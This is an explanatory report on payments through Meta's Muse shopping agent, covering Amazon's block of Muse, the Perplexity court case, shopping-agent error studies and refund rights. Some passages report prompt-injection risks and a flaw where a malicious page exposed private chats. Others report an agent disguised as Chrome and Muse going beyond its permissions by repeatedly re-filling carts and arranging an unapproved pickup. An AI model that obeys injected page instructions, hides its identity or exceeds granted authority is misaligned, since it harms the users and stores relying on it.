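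If a store doesn't accept Link, Muse pays with a single-use virtual card from Link. The card has a number like any other but exists only in software. The store processes the purchase as an ordinary card payment and doesn't need an arrangement with Stripe or Meta.

If the running shoes from the earlier example came from a store that accepts neither Shop Pay nor Link, Muse would open the store's website in its browser, put the shoes in the basket and fill in the delivery form until the page showed a total of $102.12. The user would approve that total in the chat. Link would then issue a card for this purchase, and Muse would enter that card's number at the checkout. The user's own card number would stay with Stripe.

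### Link and Shop Pay compared

| | Link, where the store accepts it | Link's single-use card | Shop Pay direct checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores covered | More than a million | Potentially any store that takes cards and doesn't block Muse | Eligible Shopify stores that sell to the US |
| What the merchant does | Accepts Link | Accepts cards | Leaves two default settings on |
| What the agent handles | A saved method, without the underlying details | A temporary card number | A one-time token or a saved card's ID |
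| If the page changes | Muse may get stuck if it has to use the page | Muse may get stuck | Little or no effect |

Paying with a single-use card works at the most stores, but this method also breaks most easily because Muse has to use the store's web page, and the page's layout can change. Shop Pay direct checkout uses structured messages, so a new layout doesn't affect it.

A price change could interrupt either kind of purchase. Stripe describes the virtual card as "scoped to the approved purchase", but doesn't specify whether this limits the amount, the store or both. If the limit is exactly $102.12 and the store raises the delivery charge by $2, the payment should fail, and Muse would have to ask the user again. If Link allows some leeway, the purchase could go through at a price the user never approved. Because the card works only once, the second charge might also fail if a store sends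 an order in two parcels and charges for each separately.

Shopify says its one-time token fails if the total, currency or destination differs from what the buyer confirmed. Stripe mentions approval of the total but no check on the delivery address, so Link might not flag the payment if a malicious web page tricked Muse into sending the shoes elsewhere.

Once Shop Pay is available, it would be the better choice at eligible Shopify stores for a Muse user who has both Shop Pay and Link. Link is more useful overall because most online stores aren't on Shopify.

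### Purchase protection

When Stripe announced Link in Muse, it promised users control over each payment but did not mention compensation for goods that arrive damaged or never arrive. Approving a total and hiding a card number can prevent some unwanted charges, but neither gets the user a refund if a store sends the wrong item.

Anyone relying on Link to cover a bad purchase should therefore check its terms first. Protection at businesses that accept Link might not extend to purchases made with a single-use card at other stores. The terms might also exclude certain products or treat an agent's orders differently from the account holder's own.

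Shop Pay's token checks can't detect a faulty product either, because they compare payment details. Neither Meta nor Shopify appears to have announced a purchase protection scheme for Shop Pay orders in Muse.

### Amazon's block

On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, people who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a pop-up with the message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon said it had started blocking Muse on Sunday evening, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, summarises Amazon's concerns as security, privacy and transparency.

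Amazon made several more specific complaints, according to Constantin:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would access the store.
- Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses.
- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It scrapes data from their accounts.
- It bypasses Amazon's personalised pages and shows people products that ignore their shopping history.

Constantin reports that three news outlets asked Meta about the block and got no answer. The closest Meta has come to a reply is the promise in its launch post that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and that they go into secure storage. Amazon, however, objects to Meta storing Amazon customers' passwords at all, so both companies could be right about the facts.

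Identifying itself might not be enough for Muse to satisfy Amazon. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed both rules could look at running shoes but couldn't log in to a customer's account to buy them.

Amazon was already trying to keep out other companies' AI in August 2025, when it added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others to its robots.txt file, as Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports. The file lists the parts of a website that bots should avoid, but it works only if they comply. Kaziukėnas, who later inspected Muse's code, spotted the change and saw it as an attempt to stop companies from training their models on Amazon's data. The September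 block, by contrast, stops an agent that is shopping for a particular customer.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported a few days later that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. There is no sign that Amazon has since let Muse back in or that Meta has agreed to remove Amazon, so the block is probably still in place.

Link can't get around Amazon's block, because Muse has to reach the checkout before it can use a total the user approves or a valid card Stripe supplies. Muse may still be able to recommend a product Amazon sells, which the user can then buy in their own browser.

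### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's main legal fight over shopping agents is with Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon says that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, but that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised Comet's assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

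Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win, and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put that order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

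On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Its decision depended on how Comet works, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer, and only the user's browser contacts Amazon. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

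The judges therefore found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon also argued that Perplexity gained access by using the assistant as its tool. The judges rejected this too, because in their view the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They added that the law applies to access by a person, and that the assistant is a tool "however advanced" it is.

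They also worried that Amazon's argument could make customers criminally liable. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so if Perplexity's assistant violated it, a customer who used the assistant could be guilty of helping. Courts usually resolve doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in favour of the accused.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court turned Amazon down on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

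Amazon's claims against Perplexity continue in the district court, as ComplexDiscovery points out, because the appeals court decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to succeed to justify an early order. On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint there. The complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and cites Perplexity's own servers as evidence. If the disputed statement was about whether those servers contacted Amazon, proving it false would undermine the fact on which the August ruling rests.

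The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit shopping agents. It removed an order against Perplexity but left Amazon free to use technical blocks and enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's analysis, illustrates how much those terms can matter with the case of hiQ, a data company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important appeal under the CFAA, but the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

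A contract claim over Muse might be less straightforward, because it was Amazon's customers who agreed to its conditions. Amazon could try to show that Meta also accepted them, or that Meta wrongly induced customers to break them, which is known as tortious interference. Wilson Sonsini lists tortious interference among the claims the appeals court left open.

### Why Muse's cloud browser may matter

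Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers, so Meta's computers contact the store directly. That fact was missing in Perplexity's case. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid such connections, and Ropes & Gray warns that the result may be different when an agent communicates directly with a store's servers.

An older Ninth Circuit case, which Meta won when it was still called Facebook, would help Amazon here. Power Ventures ran a service that caused messages to be sent on Facebook's website, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. The judges in the Perplexity case noted that the earlier court had mostly considered whether Power Ventures had permission, and had assumed that it accessed Facebook's servers. If Amazon sued Meta, it could argue that Muse is more like Power Ventures' service than like Comet, and that Amazon's request to be removed from Muse shows that Meta had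 no permission.

Meta could reasonably reply that the user is still the one who accesses Amazon, and that it shouldn't matter whether the browser is on a laptop or in a data centre. Each Muse user has a separate virtual machine, which Meta could compare to a rented computer that the user controls from a phone. The user asks for the purchase, can watch the browser and must approve the order.

Amazon could reply that Meta owns and runs the machine, and that Muse keeps working after its user has closed the app. ZwillGen notes that the appeals court did not decide how much control a developer can have over an agent before the developer itself counts as accessing the store. Meta's position therefore looks weaker than Perplexity's, but no court has ruled on a design like Muse's. September's reports describe a request and a technical block but don't mention a lawsuit against Meta.

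Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, argues that the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. This would have a practical drawback for Meta, because an agent on a phone or laptop can't easily keep watching a price once the device is off.

None of this should affect Shop Pay direct checkout. The merchant has accepted Meta's terms and Shopify's system is set up to receive Meta's requests, so it would be hard to argue that the access is unauthorized.

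### The store's control and the customer's choice

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work with restaurants and airlines that have agreed to take part. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon made the same comparison when it objected to Comet, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*.

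The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the public, whereas Muse shops for one person who already has an Amazon account. That is more like asking a friend to place an order, which doesn't require the store's consent. But unlike a friend, Meta keeps many customers' passwords on its servers. If an attacker got into that storage or manipulated the agent, Amazon would have to deal with hijacked accounts and disputed orders at a scale that no friend could cause.

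This makes security Amazon's strongest argument. Amazon can't easily distinguish an undisclosed agent from a thief using a stolen password, so it has good reason to insist that agents identify themselves. Security is a weaker reason to ban agents altogether, because Amazon could instead offer a secure way for them to place orders.

SiliconANGLE (2025) also suggested that Amazon's real issue with Perplexity might be the tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue that Amazon could lose. Brands pay to show their products to people searching Amazon, and an agent can skip those placements. A retailer is entitled to protect its income, but this interest can conflict with the customer's. For example, someone who asks for the best running shoes under $120 may prefer an agent that ignores paid placements.

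Customers also have an interest in choosing who shops for them. In the August opinion, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Firefox maker Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The News/Media Alliance (2026), whose members are publishers with their own websites to protect, supported Amazon.

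Amazon's own shopping agent weakens the company's argument about consent. Its Buy for Me feature uses an AI agent to buy products from other retailers' websites for Amazon shoppers. Gehan and McLaughlin report that some small retailers objected that Amazon had listed their products without permission. This suggests that Amazon is less strict about other stores' right to refuse than about its own, though it doesn't make Amazon wrong about Muse's security.

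### Why Shopify's incentives differ

Shopify earns money when its merchants sell more. It collects its usual processing fee on a sale through Muse even if the customer never visits the merchant's website, so it has good reason to welcome agents that find its merchants new customers.

People already often begin their shopping searches on Amazon, which profits from its own sales, fees from other sellers and advertising. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* says agents threaten Amazon's direct relationship with customers, its advertising and its control of shopping data. Muse could compare Amazon's price with those of a dozen other stores before the user saw an Amazon page.

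Amazon would also rather have shoppers use its own assistant. In May 2026, it added Alexa for Shopping, which can compare and suggest products, to its search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). That assistant keeps customers on Amazon who might buy elsewhere if they used Muse.

Shopify also restricts which agents it allows, and its rules on identification and permission are close to what Amazon demands. The main difference is that Shopify has given approved agents a way to buy.

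Some Shopify merchants don't share Shopify's incentives. A shop that depends on people browsing its website has some of the same reasons as Amazon to be wary of Muse, but far less power to negotiate with Meta. Amazon is large enough to block Muse and still expect many customers to come.

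## Wrong orders, fraud and refunds

An order can go wrong even at a store that allows Muse. The agent may pick the wrong item, or the buyer may approve a poor choice. A web page or product listing may manipulate the agent, or someone else may get into the buyer's account. Shop Pay's payment checks help with some of these problems, but they don't cover the quality of the product.

No published test or incident appears to involve a Shop Pay purchase in Muse. The best evidence comes from experiments on other agents and from what Muse has done elsewhere.

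### When the agent picks the wrong item

If a user asks for running shoes in size 9 and Muse orders size 8, Shop Pay's checks wouldn't catch the mistake because the total, address and card are all correct. The main safeguard is Muse's approval request, which helps only if it shows the size and the user reads it.

Agents also buy things the user didn't ask for. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a September study of models that anyone can download, compared each agent's final cart with the cart it should have filled. The best agent, Qwen3.5-35B, achieved its goal 66% of the time. It found 85% of the items it should have bought, but about 11% of the items in its cart didn't belong there. Five agents that achieved their goals less often had more accurate carts. An unwanted item raises the total, so a user is more likely to notice it than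 a wrong size.

An agent may also be too ready to buy. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents played customers using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. When they could choose whether to buy, they added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. Their product choices also differed from people's. The September 2025 experiment is old by AI standards and involved role-play, so it is weak evidence about Muse.

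Better software around a model can prevent some mistakes. *HarnessX* (2026) used a simulated store called WebShop to test a system that repeatedly revises this software. By June 2026, the revisions had reduced the number of agents stuck in search loops, and wrong products made up 46% of the remaining failures. Some agents chose from the wrong category, while others settled on a weak match before comparing alternatives. Direct checkout in Muse could similarly leave wrong products as a large share of failures, because structured messages remove most of the navigation but the agent still chooses the product.

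A product the user didn't expect can still be a valid choice. *EComAgentBench* (June 2026) gave seven models long shopping tasks in which they had to piece together a buyer's preferences. In 17 cases, GPT-5.4 chose a different product from the one the researchers had in mind. They checked all 161 requirements in those cases and found that every product was a valid alternative.

Shoppers also change their minds. *RealWorldShop* (2026) argues that many tests focus on the final item and leave out how a decision develops during a shopping session. An agent that handles a fixed request well may do worse when a user sees the first results and decides to look for trail shoes instead.

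### When the buyer approves a poor choice

The approval step can't protect a buyer who agrees to buy a bad product. Buyers can protect themselves by reading reviews before approving and by knowing the store's return policy.

The agent's advice may contribute to wrong orders. *CARTBench* (2026), a November test of shopping advice for complex and ambiguous requests, found that every model it tested sometimes claimed product features without evidence, promised without good reason that a product would suit the user, and treated unknown preferences as settled. For example, an agent might turn "cushioned sole" into a promise that the shoes will help the user's sore knee. The first two kinds of mistake caused most of the failures on the test's core criteria, although the researchers used AI to help classify them.

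An agent can state the right price but describe the product incorrectly. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B invented product attributes at rates of 0.236 and 0.252, compared with about 0.055 for the other six models. Their error rates for prices and other numbers were much lower, at 0.033 and 0.029.

The agent's choice also depends on which products a store shows it. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. A user who approves "the best running shoes under $120" may be approving only the best pair the store chose to show.

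*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced a way to study what influences an agent's choice of product. An AI model that can interpret images shops in a mock store, where the researchers vary the listings at random to measure whether a particular change causes the agent to choose a different product. The study doesn't mark choices as right or wrong, because shoppers can reasonably want different things. It also examines how products' market shares would differ between agents. If millions of people used the same agent, even a slight bias towards one brand could shift a lot of sales to that brand.

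*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises other studies that found such biases. Some found that agents' buying patterns depend on the model, and others that agents can overspend when they negotiate with each other. The paper's own April 2026 study described a shopper to agents in words, with no explicit numerical limits. People may well instruct Muse this way, but it would have a clear spending limit if they said "under $120, including delivery" instead of just "I like good shoes".

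### When a page or listing manipulates the agent

Meta's classifiers, Sentinel and Shop Pay's address check may stop some attacks, such as hidden instructions on a web page to send an order elsewhere. A dishonest product description is harder to stop. If a seller invents an award for its shoes and Muse recommends them because of it, the order still has the right buyer, address and total, so the software may have nothing suspicious to detect. The buyer sees the recommendation but may not see what it was based on.

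Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (October 2025) lets researchers study this in a simulated market, where agents for customers and businesses search for each other, exchange messages, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. The study used invented customers and businesses to measure how much both benefited from the market and how vulnerable the agents were to manipulation and bias. A purchase through Shopify Catalog should give sellers fewer chances to manipulate the agent, because Muse reads a listing and doesn't have to talk to a seller's agent. But sellers can still write listings to appeal to AI, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* predicts that they will use their own agents to do it.

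Muse itself has had security flaws of this kind. In November, the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*). NebuSec said that Meta had closed the flaws before the research came out and that no real users were affected (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta Muse*). Meta had not publicly confirmed this by 22 November. Direct checkout would reduce the risk because Muse wouldn't have to open the store's pages, but it might still read reviews on other sites.

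### When someone else gets into the account

A thief who takes over a Muse account may also be able to answer Muse's approval requests. A separate confirmation in Shop Pay could still stop the order if it required the buyer's own phone or passkey, but a spending budget would remove that confirmation for any order within the limit.

Researchers found two flaws in September that could have given outsiders this sort of access. Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a user's Mac could take over their Muse session (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Meta fixed the Mac app within a day. Another researcher reported a flaw that could have let an attacker reach a user's virtual machine, and Meta strengthened its safety warning (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found*).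 There is no evidence that anyone used either flaw to buy something.

### Muse's mistakes outside Shop Pay

In October, Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, asked Muse to put 10 new listings from a favourite brand into a cart at The RealReal, which sells secondhand luxury goods. The store holds items in a cart for 20 minutes. Each time the holds expired, Muse put the items back in the cart, which kept them from other shoppers for hours, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). Sato never intended to buy them. Muse's rule about asking before a purchase wouldn't prevent this, because filling a cart isn't a purchase.

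Muse has also made an unwanted commitment for a seller. Matt Robb of Toronto had given Muse standing permission to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. In late September, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from Robb's building while he was away. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, says Robb had expected Muse to ask again before arranging a visit.

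A Shop Pay order shouldn't go wrong in quite this way, because Muse needs approval for each purchase. But Robb's experience shows that a user can misjudge how much a permission covers.

### Asking for a refund

A buyer with a problem should contact the store first, since Shopify's merchants are responsible for what they sell. Shopify advises looking for the store's contact details in the order confirmation. If the store hasn't responded or resolved the problem after 30 days, the buyer can report the order to Shopify. The report form requires the email address used for the order, so the buyer may need to check which address Muse gave the store.

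What the store owes depends on whose mistake it was. If Muse ordered size 9 shoes and the store sent size 8, the store hasn't delivered what the buyer paid for. If Muse ordered size 8 by mistake, the store sent what was ordered, and the buyer has to rely on its return policy. The buyer may have to pay for return postage, or keep the shoes if the store doesn't accept returns.

Shopify accepts little responsibility for either mistake. In its Consumer Terms of Service, Shopify (2026) says it is not a party to the sale. Where the law allows, it limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the shopper has paid Shopify in the past year. Most shoppers pay the merchant, not Shopify, so the limit will usually be $100. A 2024 version of Shopify's *Shop Pay Merchant Terms* also states that Shopify "cannot intervene" in disputes over Shop Pay transactions.

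A buyer who pays in instalments has a separate agreement with Affirm, the company that runs Shop Pay's instalment plans. Returning the purchase may not stop the repayments straight away, so the buyer should contact Affirm as well.

Shopify's consumer terms also forbid people to use agents that it hasn't authorized in writing. This shouldn't cause trouble with direct checkout, which Shopify itself announced. But Shopify's permission may not cover Muse pressing an ordinary Shop Pay button in its browser, in which case the user could break the terms without knowing it.

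Meta doesn't appear to have promised refunds for Shop Pay orders that Muse gets wrong. Shopify tells merchants in its terms that it isn't responsible to them "or anyone else" for an AI service's part in a sale. The terms also let Shopify send Meta order updates, so Muse may be able to tell a buyer where the parcel is.

Link, the other way to pay in Muse, has clearer rules. Meta advertises Link's coverage for lost and damaged items on eligible purchases, according to PPC Land. But Link won't refund someone because their agent chose the wrong product, and tells them to contact the company that runs the agent, which for Muse is Meta.

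### Disputing the charge

If the store refuses to help, the buyer can ask their card issuer for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The store's payment company returns the money and charges the store a fee. Shopify lists poor product quality and unauthorized payments among the possible reasons for a chargeback.

Banks put disputes over agents' purchases in the same categories as other card disputes, according to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*. A buyer therefore has to decide whether to report fraud or complain about the goods. Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, advises them to keep proof of the buyer's permission, the approved cart and the agent's identity for each order.

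*Get In, Decide, Prove* (October 2026), a paper on how well stores serve agents, argues that a dispute can depend on what the store showed the agent and what the agent accepted. A saved copy of a listing that promised waterproof shoes could help the buyer, while an approval request that clearly displayed size 8 would help the store.

US law limits what people owe for unauthorized charges. According to the FTC, the country's consumer protection agency, the limit is $50 for a credit card. It is also $50 for a debit card if the cardholder reports the loss or theft in time, but can be much higher if they wait. Shopify's terms make shoppers responsible for unauthorized use of their login details, but they can't remove the legal limits on what a card issuer may collect.

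These limits may not apply to an agent the buyer authorized. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, a charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder didn't benefit. Someone who connected Muse to Shop Pay and approved the order would struggle to show that the charge was unauthorized, even if Muse picked the wrong shoes.

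Regulation E covers debit cards. If a consumer gives someone else a card or another means of access, the rule generally treats that person's payments as authorized until the consumer tells the bank they no longer are. Disconnecting an agent may not be enough, so the buyer should also call the bank.

Credit card customers have a separate right to dispute goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to deliver. They generally have 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. For a US credit card, the likely outcomes are:

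| What happened | Whom to contact | Case for a card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The store sent different shoes from those ordered | The store, then the card issuer | Strong |
| Muse ordered the wrong size and the buyer approved it | The store | Weak |
| Muse placed an order without the required approval | The store, Meta and the card issuer | Unsettled |
| A stranger used the account | The card issuer, Shopify and Meta, immediately | Usually strong |

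The law is unsettled when an authorized agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a buyer tells an agent to spend no more than $120 but gives it a Shop Pay budget of $400, and the agent buys a $300 jacket. The buyer could argue that the agent had no authority to place the order. The card issuer could reply that the budget gave the agent apparent authority, because Shop Pay and the store couldn't know about the $120 limit.

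Regulators wrote both rules for cards used by people. It isn't clear whether software counts as a "person", or whether linking a wallet to an agent is like handing someone a debit card. An order caused by hidden instructions on a web page would be even harder to classify, because an attacker would have controlled an agent that the buyer had authorized.

### Trust and early use

Only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, according to a Visa and Harris Poll survey that Chargeflow cites. The survey ran from 26 to 28 May 2026, before Muse came out, and questioned 2,065 adults.

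Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reports a *Vogue* Business survey in which only 31% of respondents were willing to let an AI agent shop for them, even one that knew their tastes and past purchases. Only 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations, and 72% would refuse to share their card details. Sataua doesn't give the sample size. Some of the questions were about fashion and beauty, where people may care more about choosing for themselves than they do with routine purchases such as printer paper.

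Shop Pay partly addresses concerns about card details, but it does less to address concerns that an agent will choose badly or spend too much.

Muse nevertheless became popular quickly. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reports that it was first in Apple's App Store on 22 September, ahead of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a research company, estimated 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, as Columbus reports, and 3.4 million by the end of September, according to Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026). Meta later counted more than 10 million accounts, but that figure isn't directly comparable because people can use Muse without downloading the app.

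The surveys and the adoption figures are compatible. If 23% of US adults trust AI with payments, that is roughly 60 million people, several times the number of Muse accounts. Many users may also want Muse for email or travel plans and never let it buy anything.

Downloads are a poor guide to how many people will use Shop Pay in Muse. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) argues that shoppers may not want to buy inside an agent, citing OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which closed even though OpenAI had signed up merchants.
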